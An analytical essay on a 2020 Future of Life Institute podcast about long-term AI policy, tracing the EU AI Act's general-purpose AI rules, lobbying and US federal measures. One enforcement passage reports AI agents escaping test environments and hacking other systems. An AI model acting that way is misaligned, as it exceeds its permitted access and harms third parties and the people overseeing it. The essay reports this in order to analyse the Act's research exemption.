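# Nicolas Moës and Jared Brown on why current AI policy matters in the long term (2020)

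## The episode and the state of AI policy in February 2020

The Future of Life Institute's *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* is a podcast episode about whether the AI laws and guidelines that governments write today affect the dangers of much more capable AI later. Lucas Perry, who hosted the institute's AI Alignment Podcast, discussed this with two AI policy professionals, Nicolas Moës in Brussels and Jared Brown in Washington. The episode came out on 18 February 2020 and runs for about 71 minutes.

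The danger they had in mind comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. A program that could read medical scans, draw up a hospital's budget and then teach itself contract law would come much closer to AGI than one that only finds tumours on scans. People who worry about AGI fear that it could cause human extinction if its aims conflicted with human values. By 2020 several well-known books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, had set out that fear at length. Perry wanted to know what anyone could do about the danger through ordinary politics.

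The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that makes grants, runs educational outreach and lobbies governments to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. Brown was its Senior Advisor for Government Affairs and held a similar post at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). He had come from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress. In *GCRI Welcomes Special Advisor Jared Brown*, Baum praised his "very practical knowledge" of how the US government works. Brown later became FLI's Director of U.S. and International Policy, the title given in *Jared Brown*, an undated profile by the Washington think tank CNAS.

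Moës was the Brussels representative of The Future Society, another nonprofit concerned with AI governance. He is an economist who wrote his Oxford master's thesis on institutions that could solve the "tragedy of the commons", in which each party acts in its own interest and together they ruin something they all share. He became The Future Society's executive director in 2024. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Nicolas Moës*, he also worked on the drafting of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

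All three speakers shared the same worry, and two of them worked for the same organisation. None of them argued the opposite case, so any objections have to be drawn from other sources or from the guests' own admissions.

### From principles to binding law

Moës began with the market, where companies had put AI into more products than ever before. He thought some of this was hype, but some of it showed up in profits. The effect of Facebook's algorithms on recent history had also alarmed the public and officials. So a policy window had opened, a period in which governments are ready to act on an issue and want advice. In such a period, an official who hears that someone knows about AI may ask that person for a position paper.

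The interest was recent; Brown recalled that in 2016 or 2017 Congress had held a few hearings, and people in American politics still mostly discussed artificial intelligence as science fiction. Since then, governments, companies and nonprofits had largely produced soft law, meaning principles and guidance that are not legally binding. Brown estimated that there were "80 some odd" sets of principles, with FLI's Asilomar AI Principles among the earliest. He thought the most substantial were the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, because so many governments had signed them.

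Hard law consists of binding statutes and regulations, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Companies that break it can face heavy fines. Both guests believed that AI policy was then moving from soft law to hard law, and their best evidence came from Brussels. AI had been an issue in the short campaign of the new president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Distrust of technology firms was high, while industry complained that Europe was doing nothing about AI. An expert group on liability had already recommended changes to the rules on defective products, and Moës pointed out that legislators could write these changes directly into law. The Commission was also about to publish a white paper with its options for regulating AI, which came out on 19 February, the day after the episode. Moës expected legislation within the Commission's five-year term,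 and the AI Act did enter into force on 1 August 2024.

He described disagreement in Brussels. The Commission had appointed about fifty experts to draw up ethical principles, and some of them wanted to rely entirely on self-regulation because they thought society would notice unfair or unsafe systems and deal with them as they arose.

Brown had less evidence from the United States. Regulators had dealt with AI in particular sectors, such as housing, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, but no law or regulation covered AI in general. His main example was a draft memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which set out principles for federal agencies to follow. The office's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) had appeared in the Federal Register on 13 January, and the public had until 13 March to respond. Brown described the memo as a call for "further AI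 regulation and non-regulatory actions", and said that people were looking for ways to give it a longer-term focus.

That description is generous. Safety and flexibility are among the ten principles that Vought (2020) set out in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. But Vought, the budget office's acting director, also told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to prefer voluntary industry standards. He limited the memo to "narrow" AI, which handles specialised tasks. He excluded "strong" or "general" AI, which he defined partly by its ability to match or outdo a human across many fields or to improve its own cognitive abilities. An advocate worried about AGI was therefore commenting on a memo that excluded AGI in its opening pages. The memo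 also excluded the government's own use of AI, so although Brown named the Department of Defense among the agencies the principles would guide, they could not have applied to the military's own systems.

Some commenters wanted no move to hard law. The American Action Forum's *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020) argued for governing AI by soft law. Brown observed that the US tends to restrict technologies as a precaution less often than the EU does. This evidence suggests that the shift to hard law was well under way in the EU but had barely begun in the US.

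Timing mattered to both men because of path dependence, the tendency of early decisions to narrow or steer later ones and make it harder to change course. A country that builds its first railways to one gauge, for example, will usually build the next line to the same gauge, even if another would work better. Moës thought the first AI law would "shape the box in which future legislation can evolve". Brown added that governments typically return to an issue only every five or ten years, so someone who brings a brilliant idea three years late may find that the formative law has already passed. Moës recalled a similar case in privacy law, where the OECD's old principles had become a reference point for many legislators. Countries that did not want to spend years on debate could take those principles and work out how to fit them into their existing law.

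Moës and Brown differed slightly on how open the field still was. Moës said that everybody in Brussels already knew each other and, using a chess metaphor, that the pawns were on the board. Brown would not go quite that far, though he continued the metaphor by calling industry the queen.

### Five reasons to engage

Perry condensed Moës's case for taking part into five reasons, which he read out before the interview. Each reason holds only if certain things are true of governments or their advisers.

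1. Experience with today's issues earns a hearing on later ones. Moës expected that when more general systems arrived, officials would turn to people who had spent ten, fifteen or twenty years regulating the field, and that a specialist in AGI safety could not "just walk in and claim authority". This assumes that officials pick their advisers by track record. It also assumes that AGI is far enough away for a newcomer of 2020 to acquire one.

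2. Hardly anyone in government, politics or the policy world cared about AGI safety. Neither guest had a count. They were going on their own acquaintance, and had wondered together a few days earlier how many others did the same work for the same motives. A shortage of people is a reason to join only if officials have some use for the extra person, and Moës admitted that it was still "too early" to raise AGI in Brussels policy rooms. People who spoke of nothing else, he said, might strike policymakers as irrelevant.

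3. Wording that lawmakers adopt now can prepare the ground for later policy or, more rarely, deal with AGI safety directly. The speakers called text that stays useful as the technology changes "evergreen". The reason depends on path dependence being strong in AI law in particular, and on future drafters copying old passages where they could start afresh. Moës claimed only "some chances" that they would copy a passage on safety.

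4. The skills are useful for other policy issues and causes. The guests barely came back to this one. Brown's own move from emergency management to AI is at least one case of it, and the reason works as a kind of insurance, since the effort would not be wasted even if AI policy turned out to have no bearing on AGI.

5. So little money and labour went into this work that a bit more should achieve a lot. This is largely the shortage of people over again, from the point of view of a donor or a job-seeker. It needs the further assumption that a small group of advocates can change outcomes when industry is the strongest piece on the board. If they cannot, the field may be empty for a good reason.

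Most of the urgency comes from the argument about lasting text, because anyone who wants to influence a founding statute has to be involved while lawmakers are drafting it. Someone who wants experience or transferable skills can start a few years later and lose only the head start.

### The world in which AGI arrives

Perry also hoped to close a divide between people who talked about "short-term" concerns, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, and those who talked about the "long-term" concern that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. He thought the two depended on each other, because the technology and institutions that societies choose now shape the world in which AGI emerges. The guests mostly make an institutional argument for this connection, which is that officials who deal with bias and liability in the 2020s are building the laws, agencies and habits that a later government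 will have to work with. They also touch on the technical argument that making today's systems robust is practice for making AGI safe. Brown, for instance, suggests that teaching the public about the known weaknesses of machine learning would also make people more alert to the larger risks.

Brown made this argument most fully when he asked listeners to take whatever date and description of AGI they already had in mind, picture the world at that time, and consider in which worlds humanity would cope better. He declined to debate when AGI would come, who would build it or how likely it was to go wrong. As an extreme example, he said that if a company develops AGI thirty years from now in the middle of World War Three, "that's not good". He immediately added that he was not claiming to do anything to prevent such a war.

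The example shows that surroundings matter, which few people would dispute, but not that AI policy can change them. In his disclaimer, Brown more or less concedes this for the condition he chose. The example also does not help much with less drastic choices, where people who share his worry may disagree about which world is safer.

Brown used Hiroshima as an example of how one decision can set the course of a whole field. By using the atomic bomb twice, the US showed how powerful the weapon was and that it was willing to use it. Brown argued that nobody can work out how nuclear policy would have developed otherwise. He said AI policy would have junctures that might prove as fundamental, and that people who were not present might fail to recognise them.

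The decision about the bomb illustrates irreversibility well, but it is weaker as a reason to work on AI policy in 2020. A handful of people made that decision in secret and in wartime, whereas the budget office memo was open to public consultation. Brown said that such junctures are hard to see in advance, and if so, nobody could know that February 2020 was one of them. The impossibility of rerunning history also weakens the argument, because it prevents anyone from measuring how much a given decision changed.

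His example of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, supports the argument better because it explains how current policy could help with AGI. He compared two worlds thirty years in the future, one where militaries use these weapons indiscriminately and one where governments have banned them. Governments that had agreed on a ban would have shown that they could govern a dangerous use of AI together, and they would have the institutions and experience to try again with AGI. Brown called this capacity building, and it would be useful even if nothing in the weapons treaty applied to AGI.

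All of this assumes there is enough time before AGI arrives. A listener who expected AGI within five years could change far fewer conditions, and Moës had remarked that a couple of years is "way too short" even to build a network, learn the issues and try to influence them. Public research funding is the example least affected by short timelines. As Brown pointed out, governments decide every fiscal year how much to spend on making AI safer and how much on making it more capable, so anyone who wants a different split can argue for it in the next budget.

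## Getting a hearing before the rules are written

Moës advised people who worried about AGI to start by helping officials with the AI they already had to deal with. In 2020 officials wanted help with fairness, deception and fundamental rights, so they invited researchers to workshops and expert groups. An advocate could accept an invitation, give a sound answer on a topic such as bias in hiring software, and come back for the next meeting. After some years officials would know that person as an adviser, so when more general systems arrived, at least one adviser would care about keeping those systems under control.

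In the Future of Life Institute episode, Moës also warned that officials would stop inviting people who spoke only of AGI. Those people would then never gain the experience that might have made them relevant.

Moës therefore advised some discretion. He knew a couple of policymakers who would have been keen to discuss AGI, but he called it "politically not feasible" to raise it in Brussels. Most officials saw AI as an opportunity and would have reacted badly to a gloomy opening. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's experience on the Commission's expert group supports Moës's reading. Metzinger proposed red lines for AGI and for AI that people can no longer understand and control. Nobody took him seriously, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying in Brussels.

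The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, its term for models usable for many tasks, are the best test of the advice. These models are the closest thing in the law to the systems that worried the two guests, and both guests' organisations lobbied on the rules.

### How general-purpose AI got into the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and classed others as high-risk, including some in education and law enforcement. High-risk systems had to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before going on sale. The scheme had no category for a model with no particular use. The Commission thought a definition of general-purpose AI unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes quoted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023).

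The Future of Life Institute (FLI) commented on the Commission's white paper in 2020 but began its Brussels work only in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its two staff there were Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, who had researched trustworthy AI for the Commission. FLI published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) that August. The same month, Uuk (2021), in *The AI Act*, invited readers to subscribe to a free fortnightly newsletter on the law. A newsletter like this is an inexpensive way to become known for following a bill closely, and by FLI's count it now has over 40,000 subscribers.

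In November 2021 Slovenia was chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate EU law, and it added a modest article on general-purpose AI to the draft. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, doubted that the article was any more relevant to aligning AGI than the rules for narrow systems were. France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed actual duties for developers, though lighter than those for high-risk systems.

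The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) came out in May, while governments were arguing over the French text. FLI wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems by default. Developers would have to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database and let an outside body examine them before sale. The paper focused on bias and the burden on small firms, arguing that a flaw in one model could affect hundreds of products built on it and that European start-ups would be responsible for American models they could not inspect. It did not mention AGI or extinction. FLI's approach was very close to what Moës had recommended two years earlier. It asked for requirements that would matter for far more capable systems and gave reasons that officials already accepted.

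They also found allies. Shrishak and Uuk (2022) made the case together in a June 2022 opinion article, with Shrishak writing on behalf of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

Google and Microsoft objected. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose AI systems "are not themselves high-risk", and wanted the duties to fall on the companies that adapt them for a particular use. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which was next to chair the Council, that it saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI.

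OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* summarises an interview in which Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter, recalled that the Council was then a week from finishing its draft. The Council's December text applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out the difficult parts later. In February 2023, Schyns still thought it "highly likely" that lawmakers would postpone the question, and counted this as a win for the large technology companies.

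That forecast was wrong. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the members steering the Act through Parliament, proposed to class as high-risk any system that could write complex text without human oversight. In June Parliament settled on a milder version. It dropped the automatic high-risk label but would have required developers of "foundation models", which other companies adapt for many uses, to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks.

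The three institutions then negotiated in private. By October they were considering a top tier of "very capable" models that independent auditors would examine regularly. In November France, Germany and Italy reportedly came out against any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe how a 36-hour session ended in a compromise on 8 December 2023. The final Act puts duties on developers of all general-purpose models and further duties on those whose models are classified as posing "systemic risk", mainly on the basis of a compute threshold. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

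The Act sets out the duties in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet them. In March 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code, Meyer (2025) reported that lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the EU would weaken its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. The final Code, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, is one of four risks those developers must always assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

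### What the advocates asked for and what they got

Before the final negotiations, Brakel and Uuk (2023) listed FLI's requests in *FLI Position Paper*. The table compares the main ones with the outcome.

| FLI's request, July 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One broad category of general-purpose AI, with no separate class of foundation models | The Act has one category, but adds duties for models with systemic risk |
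| Assessment by an outside body before sale | Absent from the Act; the Code calls for external evaluators, with exceptions |
| "Know your customer" checks for as long as the product is in use | Absent from the Act |
| No escape for developers who declare their systems unfit for high-risk uses | The duties on models do not depend on such a declaration |
| A new EU agency, the AI Office | The Commission set up an AI Office inside its own administration |

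FLI did well on scope but badly on independent checks, which it asked for again. An entry in the lobby register of the German Bundestag (2025), the national parliament, records FLI's request that the Code require testing by qualified and independent third parties. Exceptions in the final Code let a developer forgo external evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones after looking, or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

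The Future Society's part is harder to trace. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of the organisation's entry in the EU's lobby register, mentions memos on general-purpose AI, Europe's capacity to benchmark models and the AI Office. The Future Society's staff had three video calls with commissioners' advisers between 6 October and 30 November 2023, when the rules on the most capable models were in danger, but the entries give the subject of each call only as the AI Act.

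The best testimony for FLI's influence comes from late 2022, when NEWS.am, retelling a Politico article, reported that FLI had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act and that most people agreed it had been effective. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative member Axel Voss, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and credited them with legal and technical expertise, though he found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". His praise carries some weight because Voss later opposed the attempt to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. But insiders can consider a group effective and still not know what the law would have looked like without it.

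Other people wanted the same thing. Voss had suggested a version of default coverage in an early draft opinion. The Mozilla Foundation was explaining the issue to its readers when the best-known general-purpose systems were still GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, and the AI Now Institute later published a brief, with more than 50 signatories, against any exemption for general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had more influence than any of them. It had an estimated 100 million users by January 2023, and after that it would have been very strange for the EU to pass a general law on AI that left out the best-known AI product.

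FLI's strongest claim to influence probably concerns the year before ChatGPT, when few people outside the Council's working groups followed the subject and industry wanted the new article removed. FLI's staff helped prevent its removal, so lawmakers had a text to amend when the public suddenly became interested. AGI-minded advocates plausibly also influenced the Code's inclusion of loss of control, since neither ChatGPT's popularity nor the campaigns about bias point to that risk in particular. However, no published record connects that wording to FLI or The Future Society.

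FLI departed entirely from Moës's advice in March 2023, when it published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Mazzini complained of "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" in those months, and Silicon Continent mentions the letter alongside this complaint. If the letter did affect the Act, it did so through publicity, which doesn't require years of service on expert groups.

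### A few people against a large industry

Brown had called industry the queen on the chessboard. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, technology companies' annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, gives a newer figure of €151 million, including €10 million from Meta. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the number of full-time lobbyists grew from 699 in 2023 to 890 in 2025. These totals cover lobbying on all digital laws, including those on privacy and online platforms, so only part of the effort went into AI.

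The two nonprofits were tiny by comparison. FLI's Brussels team had three people by late 2022. The Future Society declared four lobbyists for 2023, equivalent to two full-time posts, and a budget of €1.99 million for all its work worldwide. FLI supplied €365,000 of that, so the two were not entirely independent of each other.

Industry also had more access than civil society. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to mid-October, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording beside each institution's text. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence and its conclusions are predictably hostile, but it took these meeting counts from public records.

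These figures give mixed support to the claim that a little more labour would achieve a lot. A handful of advocates got some of what they wanted against hundreds of lobbyists, but this may have been because ChatGPT soon made their demands popular. They mostly lost on independent checks, which industry fought hardest. Industry also kept its advantages after the Act passed. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, concluded that large companies had better access to the drafting of the Code and obtained a much weaker text.

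Moës's remark that there were "too few people" still held two years later. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from January 2022, Brakel and Uuk called the shortage the biggest bottleneck in their part of EU policy. Money has since become less of a problem, at least for FLI. The German Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) records about €38.5 million in donations to FLI as a whole in 2025, nearly all of it from one foundation. That could pay for far more than three people in Brussels, so the team's size now depends more on FLI's priorities and on who is available to hire.

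### Two forecasts that failed

In 2020, Moës doubted that there was room for new players, but FLI's Brussels team arrived the following year and got a hearing within months. OpenAI, another newcomer, had seven registered meetings with members of Parliament in 2023, which placed it among the top lobbyists. Mistral, a French AI company, was founded in May 2023. By that autumn, with about eighteen employees, it was the main hope for a "European ChatGPT" and a large part of why France resisted the rules on foundation models. It has stayed influential, and TechCentral.ie reports that it recently presented a 22-point plan for European AI in Brussels.

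But each of these newcomers had help from someone policymakers already knew. FLI hired a diplomat and a researcher who had worked for the Commission. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and co-founding adviser to Mistral, publicly called the proposed rules "counterproductive". So Moës was right that standing matters, but he underrated how quickly an organisation can gain it by hiring people who already have it. That weakens the case for starting early to build a reputation, at least for organisations with money. The argument holds up better for individuals at the start of their careers.

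His judgement that nobody could raise AGI in Brussels was probably correct in February 2020, as Metzinger's experience suggests. It was out of date by September 2023, when the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used her State of the Union speech to repeat a public warning by researchers and executives about the risk of extinction from AI.

Moës had pictured advocates working on narrow AI for ten to twenty years before general systems arrived, but someone who planned on that timeline would have been about three years in when ChatGPT appeared. Discretion about AGI made sense in 2021 and 2022, but an advocate who kept it up through 2023 would have been less open about the subject than the Commission's president.

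### Do such groups draw attention away from present harms?

Some critics wished Brussels had never started talking about extinction. Corporate Europe Observatory thought the subject helped large technology companies by getting their executives into meetings with senior politicians and letting them look responsible with voluntary promises about the distant future. Meanwhile, it argued, public discussion moved away from the harm AI was already doing, such as when biased software wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud.

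FLI's staff had answered a version of this before ChatGPT. Brakel wrote in the January 2022 thread that work on near-term and future concerns "can go hand in hand", and noted that FLI had backed a statement on discrimination and fairness by European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. Uuk added that people who care about bias have their own reason to worry about general-purpose models, because a bias in the model can turn up in every product built on it.

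The reply holds up well on general-purpose AI. Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of AI's present harms, was a lead author of the AI Now Institute's brief, which asked for the same extension of the law as FLI did. Google had dismissed her after a paper on the harms of large language models. Corporate Europe Observatory itself quotes The Future Society saying that companies are irresponsible to warn of AGI while racing to build it.

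The objection is stronger when applied to politicians' limited time. In late October 2023, while the dispute over foundation models was taking up much of the negotiation, the institutions agreed in principle to let companies judge for themselves whether some of their systems in sensitive areas were high-risk. More than a hundred civil society organisations had protested, and Parliament's own lawyers had criticised the idea. But companies had been pushing for this exemption for years, and might well have won it without that dispute.

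## Writing rules that last

Advocates who had gained a hearing were then supposed to write safety into legal text that would still be in use when AI was far more capable. Moës and Brown had three reasons to expect such text to last, which they tended not to distinguish. Moës expected the first laws to constrain later ones and drafters to copy old passages. Brown expected governments to leave a subject alone for five to ten years at a time.

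How often a law is revised doesn't determine how long its provisions last. A parliament might rewrite a law every year and keep the same safety clause each time, or leave a law alone for thirty years and then repeal all of it.

### How long a narrow win lasts

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, measured how long policies survive, using more than 800 American state policies that voters had decided in close referendums since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reprints his abstract. Freitas-Groff compared measures that had just passed with ones that had just failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the passing line. A proposal with 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one with 49.5%, and luck largely decided which of them became law. Counting old laws that still stand would prove little, because popular laws tend to survive and would probably have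 passed eventually anyway.

A century later, just under 80% of the measures that barely passed were in place, against just under 40% of those that barely failed. So of every hundred narrow wins, about 20 had disappeared, and about 40 were still law but would probably have become law anyway, since roughly that share of the narrow losers did. In the remaining 40 or so, the original vote still made the difference. According to Freitas-Groff, campaigners often count a win as worth only about five extra years of the policy.

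The same numbers give less support to Brown's warning that someone who arrives three years late may have missed the chance. Many of the proposals that narrowly failed did pass within the next few years or decades, after which the rate levelled off.

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that a referendum makes people care about an issue for a while, then they move on and nobody reopens it. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris had proposed instead that people who benefit from a policy adapt to it and so become willing to pay more to keep it. A firm that has hired a compliance department, for example, might defend rules that force its rivals to hire one too. Freitas-Groff found no sign that support for policies grew in this way. His results therefore fit Brown's point about attention better than Moës's view that the first law constrains later ones.

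They also suggest that AI laws will not last as long as most. Policies were less persistent when he expected interest to grow after the vote, when they directly affected more people, or when newspapers had covered the issue heavily. He also saw hints that policies that legislators can easily adjust, such as taxes, often come back weaker after a defeat. AI affects nearly everyone, the press covers it constantly, and public interest has grown enormously since 2020. Deadlines and thresholds are also easy to adjust. 40 points is therefore probably too high for an AI statute.

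### Copying from guidelines into law

The AI Act, unlike referendum results, can show whether wording carries over from one text to another. In April 2019 the Commission's expert group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety", which covered resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy and reliability. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans. The Act's preamble cites the guidelines, so Article 15 fairly clearly draws on them.

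Moës had hoped to get three things into such text: robustness, corrigibility (an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down) and value alignment. Robustness, which any product-safety engineer would also have wanted, appears more or less in full. Corrigibility appears in a modest form, since Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar. Alignment with human intent appears only in the preamble, which is not binding.

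The definition of AI is an even plainer case of copying. The Act covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as quoted in Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act*. This is almost exactly the OECD's wording. The OECD had revised its definition in November 2023, a month before the final deal on the Act, so the EU copied the improved version. The 2019 version referred to "human-defined objectives", whereas the new one allows for explicit or implicit objectives. Someone worried about AGI should prefer the new version, because the old one fitted badly with a system that pursues aims nobody gave it.

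Both passages moved from soft law into hard law within about five years. Moës expected lawmakers to copy from one statute into another after ten or fifteen years, and the AI Act is too recent to test that.

### The AI Act after two years

The Commission proposed to amend the Act on 19 November 2025, and the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days short of the Act's second anniversary. Brown's cycle of five to ten years clearly did not hold here. The main changes, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sets them out, were these:

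| Part of the Act | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties for stand-alone uses, such as hiring or education | Moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Softened: companies must support it, where before they had to ensure it |
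| Duties on developers of general-purpose AI models | Left in place |
| Prohibited practices | Added AI that makes child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images |
| The AI Office | Widened its supervision to some systems built by model developers and to AI in very large online platforms |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Her complaint is decent evidence for Moës's view. Critics had governments' attention and the backing of Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote the EU's report on competitiveness, but they mostly got later dates. The categories of 2021 survived, and even the new ban was added to the existing list of prohibited practices.

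The news is more mixed for advocates of safety clauses, because Article 15 is among the postponed duties. The robustness wording that the expert group wrote in 2019 will therefore not bind any company until December 2027, more than eight years later.

The duties on the most capable general-purpose models were not postponed, but they depend on a threshold that may become outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train it. Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, called this the best method available in 2024 but warned that the rules for such models could be out of date before they applied. Cheaper hardware brings more and more ordinary models over the threshold, while better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation.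 If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the threshold.

So the number won't stay current, but the article containing it might. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a legal change that it makes itself unless Parliament or the national governments object. It can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. Brown wanted text that was both lasting and adaptable, but those aims conflict here because the Commission can raise the threshold as well as lower it.

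Enforcement has exposed another weakness in the Act, its exemption for research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests beyond the Act's reach, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026).

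The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which poorly describes an agent that got out by accident. The Commission would have an easier case if the agents ran on a model already on sale, because its developer would have duties to maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents. The exemption will probably complicate the investigations but not stop them.

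It also illustrates the box that Moës described. In 2021, the drafters modelled the Act on product-safety law, which mostly begins to apply when a product goes on sale. That suits lifts and toys, which rarely harm the public during development. Nobody has yet redesigned the Act around the possibility that testing an AI system could cause harm. FLI is still working on the details of enforcement, and commented on the AI Office's draft procedure in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

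### Memos, orders and statutes in Washington

Brown had hoped to make the White House budget office's memo useful for the long term. The final version, published in November 2020, still covered only "narrow" AI, so the public consultation had not led to AGI being included. One passage did suit his purpose and has aged well enough. In it, Vought told agencies to set performance standards and stay neutral between technologies, because AI was changing so fast that rules prescribing technical details would mostly fail.

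But even a well-drafted memo cannot shape later policy if agencies ignore it, and hardly any agencies acted on this one. It asked them for plans setting out their authority to regulate AI and how they meant to use it. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) consists only of a statement that the department "has no information" in response. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford reported that 88% of the agencies they examined had not provided a plan.

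President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went much further, requiring developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on taking office in January 2025 (AI for Lawyers, *A New Playbook for Federal AI Risk and Regulation*).

A requirement that federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI survived the same change of president. The Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) based its rules for agencies on two acts of Congress as well as on Biden's order. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 but kept the inventories, the governance boards and the chief AI officers, according to the website PolicyRisk. The *Guidance on 2025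 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites one of the two acts, the Advancing American AI Act, alongside an order from Trump's first term.

A president can cancel a predecessor's order alone, while repealing an act normally takes both houses of Congress and the president, which is a reason to aim for a statute. But Foster argues in *Persistent unilateral action* that presidents may act alone because the groups that want a policy are too weak to get it through Congress, and that the same weakness makes the policy easy for a successor to undo. If so, Biden's reporting rule was fragile mainly because it lacked support, and advocates could not have saved it simply by asking for a statute. Foster adds that an order can last despite opposition if it strengthens the groups that favour it. The chief AI officers may be a small example, because once agencies had appointed them, every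 department had people with a reason to keep the post.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

Brown thought one of the main decisions ahead was who should be legally liable when AI causes harm, such as when an autonomous vehicle crashes into a school bus or an algorithm systematically violates the civil rights of a minority. He warned governments against encouraging AI adoption by granting blanket protection from liability. He thought people with that protection would let software make decisions without questioning them.

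Liability is a good candidate for evergreen text because it doesn't require a list of AI techniques. Anyone who would have to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, whether it is caused by a tumour-finding program or a far more general system. This incentive is weaker for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

Moës expected legislators to update the EU's rules on defective products as an expert group had recommended, and they did. The revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It states that software, including AI, counts as a product, and it lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. It keeps the central rule of the 1985 directive it replaces, that an injured person has to prove that the product was defective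 and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The core of the old statute has thus passed to its successor after almost forty years, much as Moës said happens with statutes. But for much of that time, the old text also left people arguing about whether software was a product.

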